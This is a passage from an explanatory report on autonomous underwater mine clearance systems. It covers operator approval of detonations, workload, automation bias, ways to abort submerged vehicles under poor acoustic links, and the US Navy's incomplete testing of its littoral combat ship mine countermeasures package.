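Raytheon is also working towards vehicles whose attacks would be harder for a person to approve. In August 2026 RTX (2026) announced a demonstration of HADALUS, a 34-foot (10-metre) underwater vehicle with a range of more than 2,000 nautical miles. It said the test pointed towards a single vehicle that could detect a target, find it again and engage it in one mission. The company did not mention Barracuda or say who would approve an attack. A vehicle that stays submerged far from its operators would have no boat nearby to relay a picture to them.

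Product labels do not establish who decides whether to fire. Seapower's *HII and Thales Successfully Demonstrate Expeditionary PathMaster's Autonomous End-to-End MCM* (2026) reports that in November the shipbuilder HII and the French company Thales announced a successful demonstration of an "end-to-end" autonomous system. That phrase describes how many stages of the work the machines cover, and a system could cover them all and still need a person's permission to fire.

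### What an operator can judge from a picture

The usual argument for requiring approval is that a person might notice a reason not to fire. A camera less than a metre from the object would show some of these reasons but not others.

| Reason not to fire | Would a close-up show it? | Other ways to find out |
|---|---|---|
| The object is a rock, drum or fishing float | Often | Pictures from other angles |
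| A pipeline or cable is close by | Only if it is in the frame | Charts, survey sonar |
| The object is part of a wreck | Sometimes | Charts, survey sonar |
| A diver is in the water | Rarely | Control of access, watch from the boat |
| Whales, seals or other marine life are nearby | Rarely | Lookouts, underwater microphones |
| The mine is worth recovering | Sometimes, to a specialist | Standing orders on which types to keep |

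The best reason to have a person look at the picture is that the object may not be a mine. Sonar may have shown only a rounded object of about the right size, and a camera can reveal that it is an oil drum. But coastal water is often murky, and marine growth can cover both mines and drums. An operator who cannot tell which it is needs to be able to answer "not sure" and get another view, because with only "fire" and "reject" on the screen, the operator would have to guess.

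A close-up does much less to protect divers and marine life. An explosion can injure a diver far outside the camera's view, so a clear picture may wrongly reassure the operator approving the shot. Closing the area to divers and watching the surface protect them better. The operator may only need to delay the shot until marine animals have gone, but someone has to listen or look for them.

Software can only partly protect pipelines and wrecks. A simple rule can consistently prevent firing within a set distance of a charted pipeline, but it cannot protect one that is missing from the chart. An operator who sees a pipe running beneath the mine can stop the attack and ask for another method, such as moving the mine before destroying it.

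A recovered mine can be more useful than a destroyed one because specialists can study its sensors and settings to help others sweep mines of that type, and developers can use it to make better training examples. The first mine of an unfamiliar type is the most useful to recover, but software trained on older mines may be least able to flag it as important. Recovery also puts people close to a live explosive, so a commander has to decide whether the knowledge is worth the risk. The commander could make that decision for a whole mine type and have the vehicle refer every mine it cannot match to a known type.

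Software can take over some of the operator's checking. *Context Exploitation using Hierarchical Bayesian Models* (2018) notes that operators review whether a machine's classification makes sense in context. For instance, a report of Russian bombers made with 80 per cent confidence should be treated differently over Kiev than over New York. The paper proposes a way to automate this correction. For a picture from Barracuda, as for a sonar alert, the correction would depend on how common clutter is in the area. Software can do the calculation more reliably than a tired operator, but it needs an up-to-date figure for the clutter. A person may know that the figure is out of date because a fishing fleet lost its gear in the lane last week.

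### Slow links, workload and time in danger

The case for dropping approval is strongest when the radio link fails. An enemy who jams the float's radio could stop every attack that needs approval, and a vehicle left hovering would eventually run out of battery. A person could instead approve targets earlier, from pictures taken by a separate camera vehicle, so that the neutraliser can fire without a further message. Like any advance approval, this is safe only where the neutraliser is unlikely to confuse the chosen mine with its neighbours.

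A slow but working link adds little to the total clearance time. If each approval takes three extra minutes, clearing 40 mines takes two hours longer, even if the force handles them one after another. Wilde told Burgess that clearing a minefield currently takes weeks or months. But three minutes could matter a great deal when a mine is drifting towards an anchored ship.

Workload is a more serious problem because waiting times grow quickly when an operator is nearly always busy. Suppose one operator serves several boats, pictures arrive at random, and a decision takes three minutes on average. In the simplest queueing model, with u the share of time the operator is busy:

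average wait = decision time × u ÷ (1 − u)

If a picture arrives every four minutes on average, the operator is busy 75 per cent of the time and each vehicle hovers for nine minutes before the operator looks at its picture. At one picture every three minutes and 20 seconds, the operator is busy 90 per cent of the time and the wait rises to 27 minutes. A second operator sharing the queue would cut that wait to less than a minute. High workload is therefore a good reason to add an operator before considering whether to remove the approval.

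An overworked operator can also shorten the queue by looking less carefully. Cutting the average decision from three minutes to two would reduce the 27-minute wait to three minutes. The crew would notice the shorter wait at once but might not notice any increase in wrong approvals, because the explosion destroys much of the evidence.

The argument that waiting for approval puts people in danger is weaker for Barracuda than for a crewed minehunter, because RTX places the operator far from the target. The wait can still keep the host ship within missile range for longer and delay the ships waiting to use the lane. Both effects matter, but a commander can weigh them against the few hours that approvals take. If searching takes up most of the time, removing the approval will barely shorten the ship's exposure.

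### How much protection approval adds

Approval helps only if the operator rejects some of the vehicle's mistakes. Suppose Barracudas stop beside 400 objects, of which 360 are mines and 40 are harmless. An operator who examines every picture approves 95 per cent of the mines and 10 per cent of the harmless objects. The table compares this operator with one who accepts half the vehicles' choices without looking and one who accepts all of them without looking.

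| Operator's behaviour | Mines approved | Harmless objects approved | Mines rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examines every picture | 342 | 4 | 18 |
| Examines half and accepts the rest | 351 | 22 | 9 |
| Accepts everything | 360 | 40 | 0 |

The careful operator prevents 36 mistaken detonations but also rejects 18 mines. Sending another vehicle to inspect the rejected contacts takes more time, but if the crew removes them from the list instead, those mines stay in the lane. The crew should therefore have a rejected contact inspected again unless the operator has positively identified it as something harmless.

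The assumed 10 per cent error rate for the operator may be too low. All 40 harmless objects have already passed the vehicle's checks, so they are likely to look more like mines than ordinary rubbish does. An operator who rejects 90 per cent of randomly chosen drums may reject far fewer of the drums that the software misclassified as mines. Testers need to measure operators' error rates on objects that the vehicle has actually misclassified.

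Automation bias is over-reliance on a machine's advice, and algorithm aversion is unwarranted distrust of it. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares the two among people at the US Military Academy and members of the general public. Participants used the taper of an aircraft's wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country or an adversary. After five practice trials with feedback, each classified ten aircraft, five easier and five harder. The experimenters recorded their decisions before and after they saw advice. The advice was accurate or inaccurate, carried high or low confidence, and was attributed to an AI or a human analyst.

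Recording both decisions distinguishes errors caused by poor eyesight or lack of skill from those caused by over-reliance. If someone answers correctly and then switches after bad advice, the advice caused the error, while someone who keeps a wrong answer despite good advice trusted it too little. Comparing responses to the AI's advice with responses to the human analyst's shows whether the source also matters. However, the task is simpler than identifying a mine. Participants knew which three features to check, whereas marine growth or sand may hide the features that distinguish a mine from a drum.

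Barracuda's operator also cannot make a first judgment without being influenced by the software. The vehicle stops only beside objects that its software has accepted, so each picture the operator receives is in effect a recommendation to fire. Hiding the software's confidence score until the operator has answered would reduce this influence, but the operator would still know why the picture had arrived. Mixing in pictures of objects that the software had rejected would weaken that cue but add work.

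The effect of workload should be measured separately. *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams* (2025) estimated people's rates of correct detections and false alarms at four task loads (6, 9, 12 and 15). Participants sorted objects into two classes using a decision tree, a fixed series of questions. The researchers expected that busier people might make slips, skip questions or leave objects unclassified. In a second experiment, they used the measured rates to compare two policies for dividing decisions between people and the machine.

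The samples were small. The first experiment kept data from 18 of its 28 participants, and the second from 14 of 15. The researchers excluded anyone who had completed less than 55 per cent of the tasks. That makes sense if those participants had misunderstood the instructions, but it may also have removed the people who coped worst with the load. A navy using such results to set the number of vehicles per operator would need to count unfinished decisions as failures, because each one would leave a Barracuda hovering beside a mine.

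Neither experiment used sonar or camera images of mines, so neither provides an error rate for Barracuda's approval. The Navy already trains SeaFox operators on a simulator and could use one to measure this rate. Testers would show operators real pictures of mines and of harmless objects that had fooled the vehicle, with and without the software's advice, at the workload planned for operations. If operators rejected all of 59 harmless objects, the plausible rate of wrong approval would be at most 5 per cent, assuming independent decisions. The mix of pictures should also match real work, because a test with harmless objects in every second picture would keep operators more alert than a normal watch. If only one picture in ten shows a harmless object, operators would need to judge about 590 pictures to see 59 harmless objects.

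## Stopping a mission when the vehicle is under water

An operator can keep a Barracuda from firing by withholding approval, but this does not stop the vehicle. The operator may also need to withdraw an approval already sent, or end a search because a ferry has strayed into the area. A radio command can do this almost at once in the air, but a command to an underwater vehicle may arrive a minute late or not at all, so someone has to decide before launch what the vehicle will do without it.

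The European Defence Agency's *Best Practice Guide for Unmanned Maritime Systems Handling, Operations, Design and Regulations* (2022) addresses this problem for unmanned boats and underwater vehicles. The guide is advisory, and each country decides whether to adopt it. The European Defence Agency (2025) still presents the work of SARUMS, the group behind the guide, as a safety framework for design, operations and legal compliance.

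The European guide excludes vehicles that are themselves weapons or whose main purpose is armed engagement, such as torpedoes. It covers a boat that tows sonar and a vehicle that only searches, but probably not a neutraliser. The 2021 safety guide from the US Department of Defense covers weapons, so it is more useful for deciding how to stop a vehicle that carries a charge.

### Why a stop order arrives late

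Seawater conducts electricity and therefore absorbs radio waves. The depth at which a wave has lost 63 per cent of its strength is roughly:

depth in metres = 250 ÷ √(frequency in hertz)

At 100 megahertz, a little below the band that ships use for voice radio, this depth is 2.5 centimetres, so a vehicle one metre down receives nothing. At 10 kilohertz it is 2.5 metres, but such a low frequency needs a very large transmitting antenna and carries little data. Satellite links use much higher frequencies and work only when the vehicle's antenna is above the surface.

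Sound travels through seawater at about 1,500 metres a second and can reach a vehicle several kilometres away, but it is an unreliable way to send a signal. Echoes from the surface and the seabed overlap with the signal, noise from ships' engines drowns it out, and layers of warmer or colder water bend it away from the receiver. The European Defence Agency also warns that changes in salinity can degrade acoustic communication.

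Suppose an operator 3 kilometres away orders a vehicle moving at 1.5 metres a second to stop. The sound takes 2 seconds to arrive. To save power, the vehicle switches on its receiver only once a minute, so an order that just misses one listening period waits 60 seconds for the next:

distance travelled = speed × (travel time + wait) = 1.5 × (2 + 60) = 93 metres

On average, the vehicle would travel 48 metres before the order reached it, because the average wait for the next listening period is half a minute. With the receiver always on, it would travel 3 metres. The listening schedule therefore causes nearly all of the delay, and designers can change it, although listening more often would shorten battery life.

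Each lost message adds 90 metres to the distance the vehicle travels after the operator first orders it to stop. If the vehicle receives 70 per cent of messages and the operator repeats the order every minute, about one order in 37 fails three times in a row, and the vehicle can then travel 363 metres. A vehicle that receives orders only by satellite, and surfaces every half hour, can travel 2.7 kilometres.

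The operator also has to find out whether the order worked. The European Defence Agency defines "positive control" as a chain of seven steps. The chain includes checking that the sender has authority and ends when the sender receives notice that the vehicle has carried out the command. At a range of 3 kilometres, the exchange takes at least 4 seconds. Both guides recommend treating the vehicle as unsafe until someone has verified that it is in a safe state.

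The European guide describes "control resonance", in which a controller sends a new command before seeing the effect of the last one. Repeating "stop" does no harm, but repeating "turn 90 degrees to the right" points the vehicle back the way it came.

### Levels of control and the time to object

The European Defence Agency replaces Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels with five methods of control. A vehicle may use different methods for different functions and switch between them during a mission.

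| Method | Division of decisions | Result if the person sends nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Operated | The person makes every decision | No new action |
| Directed | The vehicle proposes an action and the person approves it | No new action |
| Delegated | The vehicle announces an action and the person has a set time to object | The vehicle acts |
| Monitored | The vehicle acts and then reports | The vehicle acts |
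| Autonomous | The vehicle acts without reporting | The vehicle acts |

The guide uses the term "authority divisor" for the boundary between directed and delegated control, where authority passes from the person to the machine. The step from semi-autonomous to supervised autonomous mode falls at the same point. Under delegated control, an objection that arrives after the set time has no effect.

That rule makes delegated control hard to use under water. Suppose the vehicle in the example announces that it will enter the next search area. The announcement takes 2 seconds to reach the operator, who needs 30 seconds to decide. An objection takes 2 seconds to travel back and may wait 60 seconds for a listening period, for a total of 94 seconds. If the vehicle allows one minute for objections, it may act before one arrives, even over a perfect link.

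Lost messages reduce the operator's chances further. If each message has a 70 per cent chance of arriving and neither side repeats it, the announcement and the objection both get through only 49 per cent of the time, so about half of the nominal supervisor's objections would fail. Designers could have the vehicle listen continuously after each announcement, or have it wait for the operator to acknowledge the announcement before acting. Waiting for acknowledgement would restore the need for a reply, and the vehicle would stop making progress whenever the link failed.

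Both guides allow for times when remote intervention is impossible. The European guide calls for it during autonomous control "as far as reasonably practical and possible". The Department of Defense recommends that an operator be able to abort a mission "if appropriate and feasible". These qualifications are realistic, but a programme could use them to excuse a poor communications link that better equipment would have fixed.

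*Human-Machine Interfaces for Subsea Telerobotics* (Abdullah, Blow and colleagues, 2024), a review of remote control under water, reports that people still steer the vehicle remotely in more than 75 per cent of subsea deployments. It concludes that adaptive autonomy will need reliable communication and safe transfers of authority before it can move beyond research.

### Four kinds of stop

A command from the operator is only one way to end a mission. The other three rely on equipment or rules already on board.

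| Kind of stop | Works without a link? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Command from the operator | No | The message may be late or lost |
| Timer or boundary set in advance | Yes | It cannot take account of new events |
| Fault detected on board | Yes | It covers only faults the vehicle can recognise |
| No arming without fresh permission | Yes | It prevents an explosion but does not stop the vehicle |

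The Department of Defense recommends keeping the operator's abort function separate from the AI software, perhaps with its own communication path, so that one failure does not disable both. On an underwater vehicle, this could be a small acoustic receiver that cuts power to the motor and releases a weight, whatever the main computer is doing. The department's guide also describes, as an example, an abort switch that requires two actions in a fixed order to prevent accidental use. Placing such switches in the same position on every control station helps operators use them quickly.

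A timer can end a mission after a fixed period or after a period without contact. The European Defence Agency calls for a vehicle to enter a predetermined safe state once it has lost its command link for longer than a limit that users can adjust for each mission. A limit that is too short causes needless aborts. If a vehicle expects a message every minute, receives 70 per cent of them and aborts after three misses in a row, it will almost certainly abort by mistake during a six-hour survey. If it waits for ten misses, the chance of a mistaken abort falls below 0.2 per cent, but it can travel 900 metres before reacting to a real failure. Lost messages at sea tend to come in clusters, so the chance of a mistaken abort would probably be higher.

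A search vehicle that is meant to operate for hours without communicating cannot treat every loss of contact as a failure. The Department of Defense therefore recommends that vehicles distinguish planned from unexpected losses of communication. The European guide makes a related distinction between "deliberate" autonomy, where the vehicle has the equipment to work without contact, and "emergent" autonomy, where contact fails unexpectedly and the vehicle may be unfit to continue alone.

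During a planned silence, the crew can estimate the vehicle's position by simulating its mission plan, but only if the plan is fixed. A vehicle that can change its plan during the mission, as it can with Neptune, therefore needs firm limits on area and time. It can keep to a boundary only as accurately as it can navigate. If the position error grows by 0.5 per cent of the distance travelled, a vehicle that has covered 20 kilometres could be 100 metres outside the boundary while its computer calculates that it is inside. Planners can allow for this error by drawing the boundary 100 metres inside the real limit.

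The European guide describes a two-stage response to faults when a person is in control. The vehicle first warns the control station. If nobody acts by the time the fault becomes critical, the vehicle has to bring itself to a safe state. The first measures may be as mild as changing a setting or shutting down one component. The abort options are more drastic and include a full stop, a complete shutdown, dropping anchor and going to an emergency position.

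A preset response can be badly chosen. A Department of Defense guide describes an unmanned boat whose steering cable snapped. The boat entered its preset safe state and spun until it ran out of fuel. The guide suggests that a remote shut-off switch would have been a better design. Fault detection also does not catch a wrong classification, since a neutraliser heading for a boulder may have no equipment fault.

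With the arming lock, losing the link prevents the weapon from firing. The US guide recommends requiring at least two separate, validated messages to fire a weapon, one to arm it and then one to fire it, each resulting from a distinct action. A deterministic checkpoint on the vehicle can enforce this. If communications fail, the weapon should not select new targets, and approvals for targets already selected should expire.

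The expiry time sets the longest period during which an operator may be unable to withdraw an approval. If an approval lasts ten minutes and the link fails just after the operator sends it, the vehicle can still fire at any point in those ten minutes. Barracuda needs only a short approval because it is already beside the mine when the operator decides. If an operator approves a neutraliser's target at launch, the approval must last for the whole approach.

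Delayed messages create another danger. Suppose an operator approves an explosion at 10:00, the link fails before the message gets through, and the buoy delivers it at 10:20, when a diver is in the water. The Department of Defense recommends considering a limit on how long undelivered messages stay valid. A time stamp on the approval would let the vehicle reject it as too old. An order to hold fire should not expire this way, because carrying it out late is usually harmless.

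Tests of the stop function should cover the communication link's return as well as its loss. The European Defence Agency calls for tests of partial loss, total loss and restored communication, using simulated links and a table of every relevant combination. These tests can show that the software responds correctly, but their reliability depends on how well the simulation represents noise and echoes at sea. Sea trials would check the simulation's accuracy, but showing a low failure rate takes as many trials as showing a low miss rate.

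### A boat towing sonar

Radio works above the surface, so an operator can usually send a stop order directly to an unmanned boat. An immediate halt may still be the wrong order, because many towed sonars need forward speed to hold their depth and can sink onto the seabed or a mine if the boat stops. The European Defence Agency lists an "emergency controller stop" among the hazards that designers should assess. For towed equipment, it also lists the risks of snagging on the seabed, other vessels or the boat itself, and of harming swimmers and divers.

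A better abort for this boat may be to slow gradually while winding in the cable, or to continue into water that the force has already searched. Both options require power and steering for several more minutes, so a complete shutdown should be reserved for cases where continuing is more dangerous, such as a fire or a person in the boat's path.

A stopped boat also drifts. In a current of half a metre a second, it moves 1.8 kilometres in an hour, perhaps into a shipping lane or unsearched water. Dropping anchor would hold it in place, but in a minefield the anchor could strike a mine. The European guide calls for lights and signals to show other ships that the boat cannot manoeuvre, and for immediate notification and rapid recovery.

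### A search vehicle

The usual way to end a search vehicle's mission early is to bring it to the surface, where it can use radio and satellite links. The vehicle may hit a ship as it comes up, and its operators cannot directly see the surface above it. In its guide, the European Defence Agency recommends that vehicles surface at a place and time set in advance, and suggests considering a vehicle that waits under water until the recovery ship orders it up. The agency also warns against surfacing in rough seas. It classes a surfaced vehicle as a surface vessel, although the vehicle may lack the sensors or manoeuvrability to avoid other traffic.

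Surfacing is riskier in a minefield, where a vehicle may strike a moored mine on its way up or reveal to the enemy which channel the force is clearing. If it then drifts, the enemy may recover it and its sonar records. The Department of Defense recommends that operators be able to set alternative recovery points before or during a mission, because the original one may become unsafe or too far away for the remaining battery. The vehicle can use a point set during the mission only if it receives the message.

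The vehicle could instead settle on the seabed and wait. This keeps it clear of ships, but its battery keeps running down and the crew may never find it. It would also add a mine-sized metal object to the area, which later searchers would have to classify and perhaps inspect. It therefore makes sense for the vehicle to wait briefly and then try to reach a recovery point.

An aborted search leaves part of the route unsearched. If the mission software marks the whole route as complete, the commander could open the lane without knowing about the gap. The abort procedure should save the vehicle's last reliable position and mark everything beyond it as unsearched.

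### A neutraliser on approach

For a neutraliser, an abort has to cancel the permission to fire, keep the charge unarmed or disarm it, and move the vehicle somewhere suitable for an explosive device. Stopping the motor does only part of this. A slightly buoyant vehicle would float up into the path of ships, while a heavier one would sink beside the mine, leaving a second explosive object to clear.

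The Department of Defense warns that a vehicle recovered to the boat may still carry armed weapons and that the recovery team may not know their state. It recommends designs that let people make a weapon safe and see that it is safe. If the crew cannot confirm over the link that the neutraliser is safe, they should keep it away from the host ship until someone has checked it.

The alternative recovery points in the US guide can also be places where a weapon destroys itself or undergoes "sterilisation", which permanently disables the charge. Sterilisation seems the safer default near cables or divers. Self-destruction leaves less explosive behind, but triggering it automatically when the link fails would cause an unapproved explosion. If a navy requires a person to approve every detonation, it should also require approval for self-destruction, or confine self-destruction to an area that a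 person has approved in advance.

A stop order can also arrive too late. Suppose a neutraliser is 60 metres from its mine, moves at 1 metre a second and already has permission to fire on arrival. With the listening schedule in the earlier example, a stop order could take 62 seconds to reach it, 2 seconds longer than the approach. Requiring fresh permission at the mine prevents this problem, because the vehicle then waits for that permission even if the stop order never arrives.

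### A charge already placed

Once a diver or vehicle has left a charge beside a mine, there may be no vehicle to stop, and the effect of an abort depends on how the charge fires. If the charge explodes only when it receives a coded sound signal, the operator can stop the attack by not sending the signal. A failed link also prevents the explosion, but someone has to retrieve or disable the charge later.

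A charge on a running timer, by contrast, explodes unless a cancelling signal reaches it, so if the link is lost, the operator cannot stop it remotely. If the charge has no receiver, nobody can stop it without approaching a live explosive, and the force has to rely on keeping the area closed. A remotely fired charge is therefore better where divers or civilian boats may appear unexpectedly, but a timer may be acceptable in water that the force fully controls.

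A charge that fails to explode when it should is dangerous with either method. The operator cannot tell from the lack of an explosion whether the charge failed, the signal was lost or the explosion is late. After a waiting period, sending a vehicle with a camera is safer than sending a diver.

### Who may order a stop

A system with an abort button also needs a rule for who may press it. The European Defence Agency divides responsibility among four roles. It uses "operator" for the organisation that runs the system and "controller" for the person at the control station.

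| Role in the European guide | Main responsibility |
|---|---|
| Owner | Certification, maintenance and training |
| Operator | Safety management, with ultimate responsibility for any operation |
| Commanding officer | Overall responsibility while the operation is under way |
| Controller | Carrying out the commanding officer's safety orders and running the mission |

The commanding officer may be on the host ship, ashore or anywhere else with adequate communications. Under this division of duties, the commanding officer gives safety orders and the controller carries them out. A controller who sees a diver near a mine has no time to ask for an order, so the commanding officer should give permission beforehand to stop an attack in such cases. Restarting the mission can require a separate decision, because waiting for approval then does much less harm than waiting for approval to stop.

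The Department of Defense states that a human operator should always be able to revoke authority delegated to AI. For test ranges, it recommends considering whether several operators need the power to cease fire or abort. The European guide calls for only one control station to have control at a time, to avoid conflicting orders. A navy can satisfy both by letting one station steer the vehicle and several people stop it.

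Under the US guide, an operator handing a vehicle to another station keeps control until the operator there has confirmed receipt of all the data needed. Otherwise, each operator could for a time believe the other can stop the vehicle. An acoustic link lengthens that period, so planners should avoid handovers while a neutraliser is approaching a mine.

The vehicle also has to reject orders from outsiders. An enemy who could imitate an abort signal could halt a clearance operation, and one who could imitate an approval could do far more harm. Both guides call for vehicles to accept commands only from authorised people or systems. Checking the sender makes an abort message longer and gives it one more way to fail, but without that check the signal would be easy to imitate.

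Legal responsibility is less settled than the chain of command. According to the European Defence Agency, when control crosses the authority divisor, responsibility either stays with the operating organisation or lies with the manufacturer of the autonomous equipment. The agency also holds the controller responsible throughout the operation. These statements do not establish who is liable if a controller orders a stop in good time but the message is delayed under water and arrives after the accident.

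Whoever approves a submerged vehicle's settings before launch holds much of the authority to stop it, because those settings determine how the vehicle responds when no order can reach it. Examples are a ten-minute limit on lost contact, a recovery point near a shipping lane or an approval that lasts an hour. The European guide recommends that crews be able to reprogram these responses for each mission. A commanding officer who reviews only the route and the target list leaves the settings to whoever enters them, or to the manufacturer's defaults.

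## The littoral combat ship package: new systems fielded before testing was complete

A commanding officer has to know how a submerged vehicle behaves to choose sensible abort limits for it, and crews learn that from trials. In June 2016 the Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, proposed a long trial of this kind for mine clearance. That month the Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, concluded that the equipment the Navy was about to field would not be effective in combat. The Navy cancelled one of the main systems and fielded two others, but nearly ten years later DOT&E still could not determine how well those two worked.

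### The trial proposed in 2016

The Defense Science Board's *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016) treats trust as a problem for both designers and users. Designers have to build a reliable machine, and users have to be able to tell during a mission whether it is still working in conditions it can handle. The board wanted people's trust to match the machine's ability, because a crew that trusts it too much will use it where it fails, and one that trusts it too little will leave it idle when it would work well.

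This is difficult because a machine may use different sensor data and reasoning from a person's, and may not notice when conditions no longer match its designers' assumptions. A person who has been busy with something else also cannot suddenly take over and diagnose a complicated fault. The board therefore wanted users to be able to see what a machine is doing, predict what it will do next, stop or correct it, and inspect a record of its reasoning afterwards. For machines that learn, it suggested giving the crew the machine's training history, much like a colleague's service record. An operator could then check, for example, whether a search vehicle's software had ever encountered a rocky seabed.

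In 2016, the Navy's Mk 18 search vehicles could survey a minefield by themselves, but operators still had to process the data and a crewed vessel had to enter the minefield to destroy any mines. The board proposed a trial of three changes. Recognition software on the search vehicle would flag likely mines for a remote operator to confirm individually. A SeaFox neutraliser would find the contact again by itself, while an operator kept control of the neutralisation. An unmanned boat or large underwater vehicle would carry both, so that they could find and destroy a mine in one outing.

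Fleet operators were to work alongside the developers throughout, learning the system's strengths and limits, and the Navy's 5th Fleet in the Middle East would receive the resulting system after four years. The board estimated the cost at $60 million a year for three years, although Inside Defense reported the proposal as a three-year, $60 million evaluation.

No public record appears to show that the Navy funded or ran the trial. Parts of the idea resemble later work, such as Barracuda's request for approval beside the mine, but a demonstration against one moored object is a much smaller test than several years of use by fleet crews.

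### The equipment in the package

The Navy puts its mine countermeasures package on the Independence variant of the littoral combat ship. The ship has an aluminium hull and has to stay outside the minefield, so it sends its equipment in. DOT&E's fiscal 2025 report lists four baseline components for the package.

| Component | Carried or towed by | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Airborne Laser Mine Detection System | Crewed MH-60S helicopter | Finds mines near the surface |
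| Airborne Mine Neutralization System | Crewed MH-60S helicopter | Sends Archerfish neutralisers to moored and bottom mines |
| AQS-20C sonar | Unmanned boat | Hunts for mines on the seabed and in the water above it |
| Unmanned Influence Sweep System | Unmanned boat | Sets off mines by imitating a ship's noise and magnetic field |

The package is less autonomous than the word "unmanned" suggests. Two of the four components need a helicopter crew, and an operator steers each Archerfish through a cable. According to Military Times (2026), the unmanned boat must also stay within line of sight of the ship, which limits how far into a minefield it can work. Barracuda is to join the package once its development is complete.

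### The remote minehunting system

The ship was originally meant to launch an unmanned vehicle, the Remote Multi-Mission Vehicle, which would tow an earlier version of the sonar. The vehicle and sonar together formed the remote minehunting system.

Defense Daily's *Testing Of Littoral Ship's Mine Hunting System Unrealistic, Pentagon Office Says* reports that DOT&E criticised the Navy and its contractor for unrealistic tests that inflated the system's apparent reliability. A vehicle that works for hours on a calm test range with its builders nearby may not do so when operated from a warship. In August 2015 DOT&E warned that, without a fundamental change, the programme was unlikely to produce an effective system.

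By then the Navy was testing the whole package aboard USS Independence. According to DOT&E's fiscal 2015 report, this technical evaluation was due to run from April to June, but breakdowns extended it to August. The ship had to return to port, or stay there, for repairs seven times. Propulsion faults prevented it from launching and recovering the minehunting vehicles on 15 of its 58 days under way. The package dealt with only a fraction of the mines in the Navy's clearance scenarios, and needed extraordinary help from contractors and shore staff to do so.

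DOT&E's fiscal 2016 report gives examples of how much the ship depended on outside help with failures unrelated to the software's ability to recognise mines. When the carrier that moves vehicles around the mission bay failed, the crew waited four days for a technician to come from Australia. The loss of a power converter stopped mine clearance work for 20 days while the ship was in port.

An independent review recommended buying no more of the vehicles, and the Navy cancelled the system. The Navy replaced it with an unmanned boat originally designed for minesweeping, which now tows the newer AQS-20C sonar. That may well have been the right decision, but it made much of the test record obsolete. DOT&E had already cautioned that the 2015 data might not represent a new system, in which case the Navy would have to repeat some of the tests.

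### Readiness declared before the tests were complete

The cancellation did not include the two helicopter systems. The Navy delivered them to the fleet in fiscal 2016 without conducting the initial operational test, in which ordinary crews use a system under realistic conditions. On 18 November 2016 it declared that both had reached initial operational capability, the point at which a unit has the equipment and training to carry out its mission.

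The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Acquisition of the Navy's Mine Countermeasures Mission Package* (2018) found that the Navy made these declarations too early. The Navy's requirements for initial capability included a successful operational test, and the Navy acknowledged in its memoranda declaring the two systems ready that neither had completed one. It relied instead on the 2015 technical evaluation and earlier tests. DOT&E had said the Navy's results from that evaluation were wrong because the Navy had left out some of the data.

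The systems also had known weaknesses. At some depths, the laser did not meet the Navy's detection and classification requirements. The neutralisation system could not attack mines moored above a certain depth, which included most of the mines in some likely scenarios. A helicopter could therefore find a near-surface mine that the package could not destroy, and the commander would have to call in a separate team of explosives specialists. The Navy's decision to aim the first version of Barracuda at near-surface mines makes sense as a way to close that gap.

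A third system, a drone-mounted sensor called COBRA for detecting mines on beaches, shows how a deadline can distort such a decision. The Navy had delayed its readiness date five times, by nearly ten years in total. In July 2017 it declared the sensor ready after the first of five test periods, and the Inspector General concluded that it did this to avoid requesting a sixth delay. The Navy removed both COBRA and Knifefish from the package in fiscal 2024.

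The Navy rejected the Inspector General's finding. It argued that the systems had met their primary requirements, that its testing balanced thoroughness against speed, and that waiting would delay the replacement of ageing ships and helicopters. Senior officials added that using the systems in training squadrons was the best way to find and fix faults, and that the squadrons had reported no problems. The practice was common. The Inspector General cites a 2017 government survey in which 49 per cent of the weapon programmes assessed had declared initial capability, or planned to, with little or no operational testing.

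Squadrons that use a system early find faults such as a jammed winch or a laser that will not switch on. But missed mines go unnoticed in ordinary use, so a lack of reported problems is weak evidence that a system detects mines well. Fielding a few systems early can still be worthwhile, as long as the tests follow.

### The fiscal 2025 findings

The Navy began operational testing of the current package in autumn 2022 and declared the whole package ready in fiscal 2023, but it never completed the remaining tests. In fiscal 2024 it postponed a test of the package's resistance to cyberattack because the equipment was unavailable, and the money for that test expired at the end of the year, according to DOT&E. DOT&E urged the Navy to test the two helicopter systems in fiscal 2025.

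The Navy ran no operational tests of the package that year. It supplied data from the fleet's use of the helicopter systems, but DOT&E found the data insufficient to determine whether the package was effective (able to do its job) or suitable (reliable and maintainable enough to use). The programme office has said it does not intend to run the missing tests. DOT&E asked the office to submit a revised test plan or put its decision to stop testing in writing.

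This finding reflects a lack of data and does not show that the systems failed. The harsher 2016 verdict applied to a package built around the now-cancelled minehunting vehicle. Both helicopter systems had shown low reliability before the Navy released them. They may have improved since then, but DOT&E has too little data to tell.

The sweep system is a clearer case. DOT&E rated it unsuitable after a full operational test in 2022 and has kept that rating. Military Times reports that the system was available only 29 per cent of the time. Sweeping requires no decisions about individual objects, so this result is evidence about machinery and repair, not machine judgment. The same type of boat also tows the hunting sonar, so if the faults were in the boat rather than the sweep gear, they could interrupt searches too.

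### What certification for a region requires

Congress had barred the Navy from retiring its old mine clearance forces without adequate replacements. According to David Chase, a Navy official quoted in *US Navy is close to getting waivers for new countermine platforms* (Fabey, 2024), the Navy Secretary had to certify that the new capability was equivalent to the old, and DOT&E had to agree. In May 2024 Chase expected approval within weeks but acknowledged "some limitations in what we are fielding".

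In June 2025, the Navy Secretary certified that the littoral combat ships and the Navy's remaining expeditionary units together met the operational requirements for mine clearance in the Middle East. Expeditionary units include explosives specialists who can work from other vessels or from shore. DOT&E's fiscal 2025 report records the certification but not whether the office concurred.

The two positions may be compatible, because DOT&E assessed the ship's package while the Secretary certified a larger force in one region. If specialists on other vessels can destroy the near-surface mines that Archerfish cannot reach, the force may meet a requirement that the package alone would not. The certification is therefore poor evidence that the package's automated parts work well, since people may be compensating for those parts' weaknesses.

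The Navy had wanted to certify its forces as a whole for some time. Inside Defense reported that Vice Admiral William Merz, then the Navy's senior requirements officer, considered it too complex to show that each capability had a replacement. The Navy planned to use a general mine warfare plan as its certification instead. Certifying the whole force avoids a lot of paperwork and matches how commanders fight, but it also makes an untested function easier to overlook.

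A 2022 law sets a stricter test for replacing the Navy's marine mammals, some of which search for mines. According to the U.S. Code, before ending the programme the Secretary must identify a replacement and the quantity needed, show that it has reached initial operational capability, and deploy enough of it to meet every requirement the animals now meet. DOT&E must concur. The test still has a weakness, because the Navy has declared initial operational capability before completing operational tests.

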